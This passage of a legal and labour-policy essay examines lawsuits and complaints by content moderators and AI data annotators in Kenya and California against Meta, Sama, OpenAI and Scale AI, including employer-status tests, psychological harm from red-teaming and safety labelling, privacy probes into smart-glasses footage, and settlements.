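The moderators gained little in practice. Reuters' *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023) reports that dozens were still unpaid when the contempt application failed that December. Majorel's lawyer later told the Court of Appeal that the restriction had kept the company from doing the work and that it had dismissed more than 200 of its own staff the same month. If so, an order meant to protect the moderators led to other workers losing their jobs.

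### Why the Court of Appeal set the ruling aside

On 20 September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal let the moderators' suits proceed and also allowed appeals by Sama, Meta and Majorel. In *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024, KECA 1152), three judges set aside Ongaya's ruling "in its entirety", along with the orders that followed from it, and dismissed the moderators' application.

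The appeal judges' main objection was that Ongaya had made final findings before trial and was "actually writing a final judgment". A judge considering interim orders must ask whether the claimants have a prima facie case, meaning one that appears likely to succeed, and whether they would suffer harm that damages could not repair. Ongaya quoted an earlier decision warning against a "mini trial", but he then interpreted the contracts, declared who the employer was and found that the work had made people ill.

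Mutemi replied for the moderators that these were only observations, and that the companies could not appeal against the employer finding because it was not among the formal orders. The judges agreed that it was not in the orders but thought it could still prejudice the trial. If Ongaya had written only that the moderators had a prima facie case that Meta employed them, he might have avoided this problem, and much of his analysis could have stood.

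The judges also objected that the evidence was incomplete and that nobody had cross-examined the witnesses, who disagreed about targets, for example. Lemma swore that Sama expected moderators to spend 60 seconds or less on each item, and that she had to review 500 to 1,000 items a day. Alwala said this was impossible because it would take about 16 hours a day. Alwala was right about 1,000 items at a full minute each, but 500 would take a little over eight hours, roughly one shift, and Lemma may often have worked faster. Meta's logs and cross-examination could probably settle the point. Alwala also swore that Sama's managers, not Meta, tracked the work, but Ongaya preferred the moderators' account without hearing either side questioned.

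The third problem was that Ongaya had granted mandatory injunctions, which require a party to act. Most interim injunctions forbid a party to do something, so that nothing changes before trial. A Kenyan court should grant a mandatory injunction before trial only in special circumstances, and only if it is more confident that the claimant will win than it would need to be for an ordinary injunction. The appeal judges were not satisfied that Ongaya had considered this test. They noted that his order on medical care presupposed illnesses whose existence and cause the companies disputed, and that his extension of the contracts presupposed an employment relationship that Meta denied.

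The Kenya Court of Appeal called the injunctions mandatory, although some, such as the order against retaliation, only prohibited conduct. It also described the review of digital labour law as a task for the companies, when Ongaya had assigned it to public bodies. These errors don't affect the central point about premature findings, but the judges could have kept the narrower protections and struck down the rest.

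Finally, Mutemi argued that the constitution lets a court grant any appropriate relief when somebody's rights are under threat. The judges found this "attractive" but said the power was "not an open licence" and that the companies also had a right to a fair trial.

They left it to the trial to decide whether Sama was the sole employer, whether control was the right test, and whether the redundancies were lawful, so who employed the moderators is still undecided. In November 2026, Ngugi was still describing the litigation as a test of whether Meta can step back from workers it never formally employed.

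Many accounts still treat the 2023 ruling as if it stood. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, an overview based on a March 2026 talk, repeats that a judge held Meta to be the moderators' "true employer", and describes September 2024 as a significant blow to Meta without mentioning the reversal. The mistake is easy to make because reports such as Jacaranda FM's *Kenyan court rules Meta can be sued over moderator sackings* led with the other judgment issued the same day, which the moderators won. Even the moderators' supporters were careful in 2023. Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* said the finding could undermine outsourcing by Facebook, TikTok or OpenAI, but only if the court confirmed it at the main hearing.

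### Should control make a client an employer?

The argument for treating control as employment is that whoever can change the conditions should be responsible for them. According to the moderators, Sama's managers could rearrange shifts, but Meta chose what they saw and how quickly they had to deal with it. If courts look only at who signed the contract, a client can set dangerous conditions and leave liability with a contractor that cannot change them and may not have the money to pay.

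Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Sama. Alwala swore that the company moved the moderators' last working day from 28 February to 31 March 2023 at Meta's request, so that the new contractor could finish setting up. Meta's lawyers insisted that Meta had no influence over the redundancies. Since all the moderators lost their jobs, Meta may not have chosen who was dismissed, but it evidently affected the timing. SCL's *Below the Filter* (2023), written before the reversal, adds that the clarity of Meta's moderation policies served as evidence of control.

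A more recent judgment may help the moderators a little, because it supports looking at how people actually worked. In July 2026 the Court of Appeal held that employers cannot use the wording of a contract to deny workers their statutory rights, as Kamau reported in *Court of Appeal Delivers Major Win for Casual Workers* (2026). But the case concerned a county government's own casual staff, so the judges did not have to decide whether a contractor or its client was the employer.

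Meta replies that the moderators had written contracts with Sama. Meta says it did not recruit them, could not vary contracts it had not signed, and could not issue work permits, which only the immigration department can do. Sama agrees that it was the employer. It says its managers supervised the moderators and enforced the quality standards, and that Kenyan law recognises outsourcing.

Majorel's lawyer argued that the court in Muscat inferred a contract because it needed one to make sense of the arrangement, and that there is no such need when a company already accepts that it is the employer. Later English law supports him. In James v Greenwich (2008), the Court of Appeal in London refused to infer a contract between an agency worker and the council she worked for, because the agency arrangement already explained what everyone had done.

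Osore (2023), in *Examining an alternative perspective*, defends Meta on broader grounds. He argues that the software and standards can be terms of a deal between two companies, and that moderators use their own judgment, which suggests they provide a service rather than work as employees. The point about judgment is weak, because nurses and journalists use judgment too, and Sama itself says the moderators were employees. His point about software and standards is better. A carmaker tells its supplier how thick a brake disc must be and sends back the bad ones, but nobody thinks it employs the supplier's machinists. Osore also warns that foreign clients may take their work to other countries, which is a serious worry for Kenya's government but has no bearing on who employed the moderators.

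The brake disc example suggests that a client checking accuracy is controlling what it buys, while one whose software times each decision, counts bathroom breaks and feeds the results into somebody's pay is controlling a person's working day. The moderators have a good case if the evidence at trial shows that Meta exercised the second kind of control, but a much weaker one if Sama's managers chose the targets and decided what to do about a slow worker. Ongaya's view that both companies could be employers seems more realistic than either side's insistence on a single one.

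### Three workers compared

The same five features can be applied to people who make preference data. In the table, the moderator's column is based on the moderators' own evidence, parts of which the companies dispute. The other two workers are hypothetical.

| | Facebook moderator at Sama | Vendor's employee rating answers in a lab's interface | Freelancer on a vendor's platform |
|---|---|---|---|
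| Tasks | Meta's system sends each post | The lab supplies each pair of answers | The platform offers tasks, which the freelancer can decline |
| Rules | Meta's Community Standards | The lab's instructions | The lab's instructions, as the vendor presents them |
| Software | Meta's | The lab's | The vendor's |
| Performance measures | Meta's system records speed and accuracy | The lab checks accuracy, and the vendor deals with slow or careless staff | The vendor's software scores each worker |
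| Pay | Meta funds individual pay and bonuses through Sama | The vendor pays a salary out of the contract price | The vendor pays for each completed task |

The moderator has the strongest claim, because all five features point at least partly to Meta. She also worked for Meta alone. Sama said that Meta was the only client of its moderation business, and some of the moderators had been there for years. This makes it easier to argue that Meta was obliged to provide the work, which Muscat requires in addition to control.

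Suppose the second worker, in a Nairobi office, compares pairs of medical answers for a lab. The lab writes the questions, explains what counts as a better answer and owns the interface, so the first three features look much like the moderator's. The argument is weaker on performance if the lab only rejects batches with too many errors, because then it is checking a product. But if the lab uses its interface to time every comparison and tells the vendor which raters to remove, it looks more like Meta as the moderators describe it.

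The argument is weaker still if the vendor receives a fixed price and sets the salaries itself. Short projects may weaken it most. A lab that buys six weeks of comparisons has not committed to any work after that, and the vendor may then move the rater to another client's project. She might work for four labs in a year with the same desk, manager and salary, and it would be odd to say that she had changed employers each time. A rater who spent two years on one lab's project would have a better claim that the lab employed her.

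The safety argument depends less on who pays the annotator, but it requires her work to be hazardous. Ongaya's finding about moderation would be relevant if she had to rate violent or abusive answers, but of little use if she compared advice on cold remedies.

The freelancer has the weakest claim against the lab. She logs in from home, picks tasks from a list and can stop whenever she likes. She would first have to prove that she was an employee at all, and SCL points out that control is harder to prove when algorithms, game-like incentives and customer reviews replace a manager. Even if she did, most of the evidence would point to the vendor as her employer, because it owns the software, calculates her score and pays her, while the lab might know her only by a number attached to some labels.

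Safety law would not help her much either. Ongaya quoted a Kenyan research institute's view that the Act treats a home as a workplace but makes the worker mostly responsible for it, and does not fully cover people who work from home every day.

A lab that wanted to reduce its legal risk of being treated as an employer could use this comparison as a guide. It could move the work to the vendor's software, pay a fixed price, leave speed and discipline to the vendor, and sign a contract that gives the vendor every employment duty. But the lab would lose some of its ability to see how each judgment was made and to correct raters who misunderstood the instructions. That could be a serious drawback for a company that buys preference data to get careful human judgment.

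## Have the Kenyan disputes reached data used to train AI?

Two disputes over work at Sama directly concern AI training data. In one, Kenyan staff labelled descriptions of violence and abuse for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In the other, they labelled images and video from Meta's smart glasses. Both led to formal complaints, but press reports describe no binding decision about the data in either.

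### OpenAI's contracts with Sama

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, to label passages about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, described the project for TIME after reading hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviewing four of the workers. OpenAI began sending passages in November 2021 and sent tens of thousands in total. About three dozen workers labelled them in three teams, one for each subject. The deal was small by industry standards; Lambert's example of a smaller contract for preference data costs $500,000.

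OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, and the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. The most junior workers, who made up most of the teams, earned a basic 21,000 shillings a month, then about $170. They also received about $70 a month because the material was explicit, and commission for speed and accuracy. Sama put take-home pay higher, at $1.46 to $3.74 an hour, but would not say which jobs paid the top rate. It said the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. The difference was therefore not all profit, but the pay was still low. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, though that figure is probably before tax, while the workers' pay is after tax.

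Three workers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. A worker would have had nearly eight minutes per passage at 70 a shift, but just over two minutes at 250, too little to read 1,000 words carefully. The disagreement therefore matters for the quality of the labels as well as for the workers' health.

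All four workers told Perrigo the job had scarred them mentally, and that counselling was rare and unhelpful because Sama pressed them to be productive. Two said they could attend only group sessions. Sama disputed this, saying licensed therapists also saw workers individually. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that their exposure to explicit material would be limited.

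OpenAI had some say over the labels. One annotator could not decide whether a story counted as sexual violence, because a character who was plainly a victim at the start later seemed to consent. She asked OpenAI's researchers, and the document that Perrigo saw records no answer. OpenAI supplied the material and at least some of the rules, which would count towards treating it as the employer under the reasoning that Justice Ongaya applied to Meta. But if OpenAI's account is right, Sama controlled the pace of work and the pay, so a court would probably find it harder to call OpenAI the employer than to call Meta one.

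### How a safety filter uses the labels

OpenAI wanted the labels to train a filter, a separate model that detects harmful text. It confirmed to Perrigo that the Kenyan workers had contributed to its efforts to remove toxic material from training data and to a detection tool that it later built into ChatGPT.

A typical filter of this kind learns much like a reward model, but it scores one passage at a time instead of comparing two. The same kind of formula converts the score into a probability that the passage is harmful. Training raises the scores of passages that annotators labelled harmful, lowers the scores of those they labelled harmless, and shifts the scores of similar passages in the same direction. The developer then picks a probability threshold, such as 0.8, above which the system acts.

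Before training a new model, the developer can use the finished filter to discard documents above the threshold, so that the model learns from less of that material. Once a chatbot is in use, the filter can also check each answer and block harmful ones before the user sees them. This second use doesn't change the chatbot, so it may keep producing text that the filter has to block.

Even a filter with low error rates can remove more harmless documents than harmful ones. Suppose that 10,000 documents in a collection of one million are harmful, and that a filter catches 95 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It would remove 9,500 harmful documents and 19,800 harmless ones, perhaps including court reports, novels and survivors' accounts of abuse. A higher threshold would keep more of the harmless documents but let more harmful ones through. Labels on ambiguous cases,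 like the story that puzzled the annotator, help determine which texts the filter removes.

The OpenAI project was safety annotation, but it produced neither preference data nor red-team data in the usual sense. The workers did not choose between two answers, and the passages they labelled seem to have come mostly from the internet rather than from attempts to make a model produce harmful text. Red-team workers who rate harmful answers do similar work, though, and may read equally disturbing text. A ruling on the psychological risks of the OpenAI project would therefore be a better precedent for them than one about Facebook videos.

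### Why the work ended early

Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022, eight months before the contracts were due to end. That February, it had begun a separate pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. Sama delivered 1,400 images, and OpenAI paid $787.50 for them. According to a billing document, some were in OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse.

According to Sama, OpenAI added instructions about illegal categories only after the pilot had started. Sama's East African staff objected, and Sama stopped the pilot and gave notice that it would cancel the remaining work. OpenAI replied that it had never wanted images of child abuse and that there had been a miscommunication. It said it could not confirm what was in the files because it had not opened them.

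Four of the workers said that managers had given them a different explanation, blaming TIME's story about Sama's Facebook moderators, which appeared on 14 February. Three days later, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior staff that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. Sama has also given a commercial reason. In a statement that the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces, a spokesperson said that the company wanted to focus on labelling for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. All three explanations could be true, but the date of Gonzalez's message suggests that bad publicity played a part.

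Most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects without the bonus for explicit material, and the others lost their jobs. One worker told Perrigo that they had protested to management, saying they supported their families with this work. The contracts ended early, so their final value was about $150,000, according to OpenAI.

### A petition missing from Parliament's list

In July 2023 four former workers on the project asked Kenya's National Assembly to investigate. Nairobi News' *ChatGPT trainers want Parliament to probe exposure to harmful content* names them as Richard Mwaura, Mophat Okinyi, Alex Mwaura and Bill Mulinya. Truthout reported their complaint that Sama had given them temporary contracts that did not properly describe the work. In Mwananchi's *How cases against technology giants could shape digital jobs in Kenya*, they also said that Sama let them go without paying them everything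 it owed or providing medical care for the harm the job had done.

Citizen Digital's *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation* reports that the moderators wanted the Public Petitions Committee to examine the labour ministry's role and every company in Kenya doing moderation or AI work for firms such as OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok. They also sought a law on outsourcing harmful technology work, and the recognition of exposure to harmful content as an occupational hazard. That recognition could have made it easier for other annotators to claim compensation for trauma.

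OpenAI acknowledged that the work was challenging, according to ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*, but did not answer The Standard's questions for *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*. Sama told The Standard that it had not completed its "pilot project" with OpenAI. That term understates the relationship, which included three contracts and several months of labelling.

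The committee appears to have done nothing with the petition. The National Assembly of Kenya's *Petitions Tracker 2026* (2026) lists 118 petitions that came before the House between November 2022 and 20 August 2026, and none of them concerns OpenAI, ChatGPT or Sama. The Assembly did act on petitions about similar subjects. A petition to ban TikTok reached the House in August 2023, the committee reported on it a year later, and members adopted the report in February 2026. Delivery riders petitioned for legal recognition in September 2024, and a committee reported on their petition within about five months.

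Most likely, nobody formally presented the workers' petition to the House. More than two dozen numbers are missing from the tracker's sequence for 2023, so the Assembly may have received many petitions that went no further. The tracker doesn't explain the gaps, and the workers may have withdrawn their petition.

A later government-backed bill would address one part of their complaint. It would redefine "employee" and "employer" to cover remote workers, specifically those in outsourcing, according to a report carried by allAfrica in July 2026. This might help annotators establish their employment status, but it would not by itself limit how much disturbing text a company could give them.

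Kenyan courts have issued no reported judgment on OpenAI's part in the work, and the four petitioners had not sued Sama when Nairobi News wrote about them. An ordinary employment claim would probably be too late now, because Kenya's Employment Act generally allows three years to sue and the project ended in March 2022. A constitutional petition has no fixed deadline, but a judge could reject one for unreasonable delay.

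### What annotators saw through Meta's glasses

Sama stopped labelling text to concentrate on images and video, and this work also exposed its staff to intimate material. On 27 February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published an investigation with Naipanoi Lepapa, a freelance journalist in Kenya. Its main finding, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta's AI glasses*, was that contract workers at Sama were seeing private recordings from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. The glasses have a camera and a built-in AI assistant. The Decoder reports that the annotators labelled, described and categorised objects in the footage so that Meta's AI could learn to interpret what the camera records.

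The annotators said they had watched people use the toilet, undress and have sex. Some saw bank cards, according to PetaPixel's *Disturbing Report Says Workers are Watching Private Footage* (2026). One doubted that the people in the videos knew about the camera, "because if they knew they wouldn't be recording". Another described a man putting his glasses on a bedside table and leaving the room before his wife came in and changed her clothes.

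Accounts differ on how much choice the wearers had, though the wife filmed in the bedroom had not consented. Fortune (2026) wrote in March that the footage came from users who had opted into sharing data for AI training, while The Decoder noted that users could not turn off some of Meta's processing.

The glasses footage is less like preference data than the OpenAI passages were, since naming the objects in a kitchen involves no judgment about how a chatbot should behave. But labelling it was plainly AI training work, and Kenya's labour court may have to consider it, because the 30 former moderators who sued in August 2026 included the labelling of glasses data in their complaint.

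### Privacy law as a second route

The Oversight Lab, whose director Mercy Mutemi also represents the Facebook moderators, used a different law, the Data Protection Act. In March it asked Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner to investigate Meta's smart glasses under sections 8 and 9 of the Act, according to BAKE's *The Oversight Lab has Lodged a Request to The ODPC*. TechCabal's *Kenyan rights group wants Meta's smart glasses footage investigated* reports that the group also asked whether anyone was unlawfully using the footage to train AI. More than 150 organisations and individuals signed a letter of support, according to HapaKenya (2026).

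On 31 March the regulator replied that it had already begun an investigation and would publish its findings, according to *Data Protection Commission launches probe into Ray-Ban Meta glasses* (Tongola, 2026). *Kenya Opens Probe Into Meta Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the regulator acted on its own initiative and that the investigation covered the use of recordings to train Meta's AI. Neither article describes a finding or an order.

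With this route, the regulator does not have to decide who employed the annotators, a question that has held up the moderators' cases for years. Kenya's Data Protection Act covers companies established in Kenya that process personal data there, even if the person in the recording lives abroad. Sama's handling of a video from a Swedish bedroom would therefore fall under Kenyan law, though Meta could still dispute its own responsibility.

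The regulator can serve an enforcement notice, which requires a company to correct a breach by a certain date. In principle, a notice could stop a vendor from labelling footage until the people in it had proper protection. Fines are capped at 5 million shillings (about $38,000) or 1 per cent of the company's annual turnover, whichever is lower. That sum is negligible for Meta, but an order that interrupted its supply of labelled video could be expensive.

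Privacy law protects the people in the footage, and the annotators benefit only indirectly. If Meta blurred every naked body before sending a clip to Nairobi, the annotators would see less distressing material, but their wages and contracts would stay the same. Meta could also satisfy a privacy regulator by moving the work to its own offices, which would leave the vendor's staff without jobs.

A class action in the United States extends the privacy argument to bystanders. The first federal lawsuit followed soon after the Swedish report, and on 31 August 2026 the plaintiffs amended their complaint to add people who had never owned the glasses but had been recorded by a wearer. The News International's *Meta glasses lawsuit now covers people who never wore them* (2026) describes allegations that Sama's staff saw children being bathed and that faces remained recognisable despite Meta's efforts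 to hide them. The plaintiffs' lawyer told Fortune (2026) that his firm had heard from many people worried about wearers recording them in daily life.

Buyers of the glasses can make the fairly simple argument that Meta advertised them as "built with privacy at their core" and that they did not get what they paid for. Bystanders bought nothing and may never have seen the advertisement, and American courts have been cautious about letting such people sue over a product. Bystanders may have to rely on a general right to privacy and show that a particular recording of them reached Meta or its contractor, which few people could know.

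The annotators are not claimants in the American case, but the complaint relies on what they told the Swedish journalists. If the case gets far enough, the plaintiffs' lawyers could demand Meta's labelling instructions and its contract with Sama. This consumer privacy case might therefore reveal more about how annotators worked than the labour cases have so far, although the moderators in Nairobi have sought similar records about Facebook for years.

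Privacy law's possible reach into alignment work depends on where the material comes from. Developers can build preference data from real conversations between users and a chatbot, which may contain names, medical details or family quarrels. The people in those conversations could complain much as the people in the glasses footage could. A red-teamer's prompts are mostly invented and contain little personal data about anyone else, so a court or regulator would have much less reason to intervene under privacy law.

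European privacy law may also become less useful to people who object to AI training. Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, reports that the European Union's member states support changes that would recognise a company's "legitimate interest" as a legal basis for training AI and remove people's unconditional right to object.

### Annotators outside Sama

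Both disputes involve Sama, where workers sat together in an office and could compare experiences. Coverage of them mentions no Kenyan lawsuit by annotators against Scale AI's platform Remotasks, the vendor CloudFactory or any similar company. This is weak evidence that none exists, because reporters have concentrated on Sama and its famous clients and could easily have missed a smaller case. But freelancers have less reason to sue. Each may be owed only a small amount, they rarely meet, and they would first have to prove that they were employees. An unpaid freelancer might do better to claim the money as an ordinary debt, but could still have trouble suing a foreign company.

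Organising is easier for office staff too. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports that in May 2023 more than 150 moderators who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT announced plans for an Africa-wide trade union. Kenyan law obliges an employer to recognise a union that represents a majority of its eligible employees. This rule works for a company with several hundred people in one building, but a platform that calls its workers independent contractors can argue that it has no employees to count.

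The Data Labelers Association, which Kenyan annotators set up, can partly work around this problem. It can bring freelancers from different platforms together, publicise their complaints and help them find lawyers, whether or not they count as employees. It cannot compel Scale AI or another platform to negotiate. Its work does not appear to have led to a court ruling about annotation, but a campaign that collects contracts and payment records could make a later lawsuit easier to bring.

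### No binding decision so far

Four known proceedings concern AI training data from Kenya: the ChatGPT workers' petition, the data protection investigation, the American class action and the August 2026 claim by former moderators. No binding decision about that data has been reported.

Press coverage has had quicker effects. Sama's chief executive announced the end of the OpenAI work three days after TIME's story about the Facebook moderators. Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the Swedish investigation, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). The publicity did not improve conditions for the labellers in either case, because their work ended.

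## What have American courts done about red-team and preference work?

American workers have sued over preference data and red-team data, which the Kenyan cases barely address, but no reported decision has resolved their claims. The largest result so far is a $12.5 million settlement between Scale AI, the San Francisco data vendor behind Remotasks, and people who worked for it in California. Plaintiffs in a separate suit allege that red-teaming for Scale left workers with psychological injuries.

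### Wage claims by people who rate chatbots

Scale also recruits freelancers through the Outlier platform. Steve McKinney worked there until June 2024 and sued Scale that December in San Francisco Superior Court. According to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), his complaint describes workers who label data, write content and evaluate a model's responses to prompts. It alleges that Scale promised them $25 to $40 an hour, then used an algorithm to reduce or refuse payment. This allegedly happened when a task ran past its time limit, according to *Scale AI Under Fire in Suit Filed by Former Worker*, and McKinney said Scale also paid nothing for reading project guidelines, asking for clarification or attending compulsory webinars.

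Rules like these can push actual pay well below the advertised rate. Suppose a task pays $30 an hour for up to 15 minutes. A worker who spends 20 minutes reading the guidelines and 25 minutes on the task earns $7.50 for 45 minutes, or $10 an hour. California's minimum wage was $16 an hour in 2024, so this pay would be illegal for an employee there but generally lawful for an independent contractor.

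McKinney also complained that he had too little time for safety work. Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024) describes this work as including drafting possible answers to questions about self-harm and violence, which could be used to train a model. The complaint gives only one side's account, but if he is right, the time limits could have harmed users as well as workers.

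A second wage suit, Rogowicz, followed in January 2025, and Chloe Agape filed a third that May. Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit* reports that she joined Scale as a contractor in November 2023, had become an hourly employee by March 2024 and moved to a salary in June. She says she did similar work throughout. If so, her status seems to have changed mostly on paper. She also says that she got no meal or rest breaks even as a full-time employee, and that software on her laptop failed to record time she spent in meetings and on the phone. Her claims suggest that winning employee status would not guarantee workers the breaks and pay the law requires.

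Scale's rival Surge AI faces a similar claim. Clarkson Law Firm, which also represents McKinney, sued Surge in the same court in May 2025 over minimum wages, overtime, unpaid training and expenses, according to the firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers*. *AI Taskers and Trainers* describes workers in the industry who compare a model's outputs, write better ones and try to provoke harmful responses, so these cases concern work that produces data labs use for alignment. Clarkson reports no outcome in the Surge case.

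### California's test for a contractor

California presumes that a worker is an employee. To treat her as a contractor, the company that hired her must prove three things, as King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* explains:

- A: She works free of the company's control and direction, both under the contract and in practice.
- B: Her work falls outside the company's usual business.
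- C: She runs an established, independent business of the same kind as the work.

Lawyers call this the ABC test. If the company fails any part of it, the worker is an employee. Courts in California start by presuming that a freelancer is an employee, so she doesn't have to prove it as she would in Nairobi.

Suppose a retired nurse in Fresno rates pairs of medical answers on a vendor's platform three evenings a week. On part A, the vendor would argue that she chooses her hours and can skip tasks. She would reply that its software limits her time on each pair, takes screenshots of her computer and can move her to a lower-paying project without notice, as McKinney alleged Scale's did. The screenshots would probably be her best evidence of control.

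Part B is harder for the vendor, because it sells labelled data and her work is labelling it. Californian judges were unpersuaded when Uber argued that it only ran software connecting drivers with riders, and the vendor might make a similar argument about raters and labs. Voters later exempted app-based drivers from the test, but not annotators.

On part C, the vendor would need to show that the nurse runs her own business doing this kind of work, and she has no clients, website or company of her own. A freelance medical editor with a dozen clients might satisfy part C, but the vendor would still have to prove part B. On these facts, the nurse is probably an employee.

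Section 2782 of California's Labor Code, a less familiar exception, could give vendors a better defence. It exempts some businesses that gather people's feedback on products, services or ideas from the ABC test, and rating a chatbot's answers could count as feedback on a product. The rater must be free from control over the substance of her feedback, use independent judgment, earn at least the minimum wage for her time and be able to refuse requests without a penalty. If the vendor met all these conditions, a court would apply an older test that weighs many factors, and could still find that she was an employee.

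Preference work would often fail the condition about substance because labs give detailed instructions. A vendor could try to qualify by loosening those instructions. That might do little harm to a project on people's preferences in tone, but it would be a poor way to collect judgments about drug doses.

Even if the nurse won against the vendor, the lab would not automatically be her employer too. Californian appeal courts have declined to use the ABC test to decide whether a second company is also responsible. She would probably have to show that the lab controlled her pay, hours or working conditions. The Kenyan labour court once applied similar reasoning to Meta.

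### Schuster and the injuries of red-teaming

Workers filed Schuster v. Scale AI, a class action about their health, in a federal court in northern California on 17 January 2025 against Scale, Outlier and a related company, Smart Ecosystem. According to *AI Trainers Exposed to 'Deeply Unsettling' Content File Suit* (Morgante, 2025), the workers say they repeatedly had to view and react to violent, graphic and sexual material for clients that included Alphabet and Meta. Neither client is a defendant, so the case is about what a vendor owes its workers, and a win would not directly bind a lab.

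The plaintiffs' account closely matches red-teaming. King & Siegel describe assignments to write disturbing prompts involving violence and abuse. Epstein Becker Green's *Tasked with Troubling Content* lists suicidal ideation, predation and child sexual assault among the subjects, and describes workers who entered such material into a model and then monitored it. Some conversations allegedly lasted hours and demanded complete concentration, because the model kept generating follow-up questions about the scenario.

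A worker in one of these conversations has to imagine the next step in, for example, the grooming of a child, type it, read the model's answer and continue. The plaintiffs report post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and anxiety. They also claim "moral injury", lasting distress that can follow from acting against deeply held values. This claim better fits someone who had to write the abuse than someone who only watched it.

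They say the companies failed to disclose how disturbing the work would be, ignored requests for support and retaliated against people who complained. They call this failure to respond "institutional betrayal", meaning the additional harm people suffer when an organisation they depend on does not protect them.

The suit claims negligence and violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. To prove negligence, the plaintiffs must show that the companies owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused their injuries. Warning workers before their first task, or providing a counsellor who responded to them, would be evidence of care. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a court can order a business to return money it wrongly obtained and to stop an unlawful practice, so it could require the companies to warn future workers. It cannot award damages for trauma under that law, so compensation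 for the injuries would have to come from the negligence claim.

Employee status could make the negligence claim harder. Californian employees injured at work usually cannot sue their employer for negligence and must claim workers' compensation, an insurance scheme that pays without proof of fault. Arguing that workers are employees could therefore help McKinney win wages but give Scale a defence in Schuster. But employees can sue an employer that failed to buy this insurance, and the law presumes that the employer was negligent. A vendor that treated its raters as contractors may well not have bought it for them.

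Proving harm across a whole class would also be difficult because workers' exposure and medical histories would differ. One worker may have written suicide prompts every day for months, while another saw two and asked for a different project. A court might find it easier to order the same warning for everybody than to decide thousands of claims about what caused each person's depression.

Scale can answer the complaint about warnings and support on the facts. When McKinney raised disturbing content in December 2024, the company said it already warned workers about such content, let them opt out and offered wellness programmes, according to *Scale AI Under Fire*. The Schuster plaintiffs describe a workplace where such measures either didn't exist or didn't work. Scale's records could help settle this if they show what workers saw before accepting a task, how often they refused and whether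 those who did then received less work.

Epstein Becker Green, a firm that advises employers, describes Schuster as pending and mentions no ruling, settlement or formal defence.

A settlement in Schuster might borrow from an earlier American case. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to moderators who had worked for its contractors in four states and said the job had harmed their mental health. It also promised more counselling and tools that muted videos and showed them in black and white by default. Counselling would also be useful for red-teamers, but muting videos would not help people who have to write the scenes themselves. They would need other measures, such as limits on the length of a conversation or a real right to stop.

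### Why the claims have produced no precedent

McKinney's case was heading for trial when the two sides settled, with a retired judge as mediator. Scale denied liability. According to King & Siegel, the $12.5 million fund covers everyone who worked for Scale or Smart Ecosystem as a "Contributor", or through the staffing firm HireArt, while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. Agape, who was based in New York, seems not to be covered.

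King & Siegel reports that a judge has preliminarily approved the settlement, meaning the judge thought the terms reasonable enough to put to the workers. The workers can object or opt out before the judge decides whether to make it final.

The firm, which represents workers, sees the payment as a sign that Scale feared losing on parts A and B of the ABC test. That is plausible, but companies also settle claims they think they would win, because trials are expensive and class actions can end in large losses. The settlement is small compared with the $29 billion valuation Scale received in Meta's 2025 investment. It averages about $2.4 million a year over the more than five years it covers, which may be less than employing the same people would have cost. If lawyers took a third and 10,000 workers claimed equal shares, each would receive about $830.

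Because the parties settled, no judge decided whether Outlier's workers were employees. A judgment for McKinney would have bound only the parties, unless Scale had appealed and lost in a published decision, which other Californian trial courts would have had to follow. Still, a trial would have made evidence about the screenshots and time limits public, and other workers could have used it.

Arbitration clauses can stop a case much earlier. A worker who signs one agrees to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, often individually rather than as a group. The US Supreme Court confirmed in 2018 that employers may require individual arbitration. This suits a vendor with thousands of freelancers, since few people will pursue a claim worth a few hundred dollars by themselves. Arbitrators usually work in private, and their decisions do not bind courts.

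An arbitration agreement that a worker signs with an outsourcing company may also protect that company's client. Courthouse News describes a suit by a worker named Velez, who signed such an agreement with the outsourcing company Telus and later sued TikTok over harm from the work. TikTok wanted an arbitrator to decide whether it could use the agreement. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, pointing out that by TikTok's logic a stranger who assaulted Velez after her shift could also insist that an arbitrator decide that question. But he decided it himself in TikTok's favor, under a doctrine called equitable estoppel. In broad terms, the doctrine prevents a worker whose claims depend on her job contract from avoiding the contract's arbitration clause.

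The case concerned harm at work, not AI training, and the result depended on her contract and claims. A frontier lab could still try the same argument if a vendor's red-teamer sued it. Meta has not had this advantage in Nairobi, where the moderators' contracts, judging by Motaung's, sent disputes to Kenyan courts.

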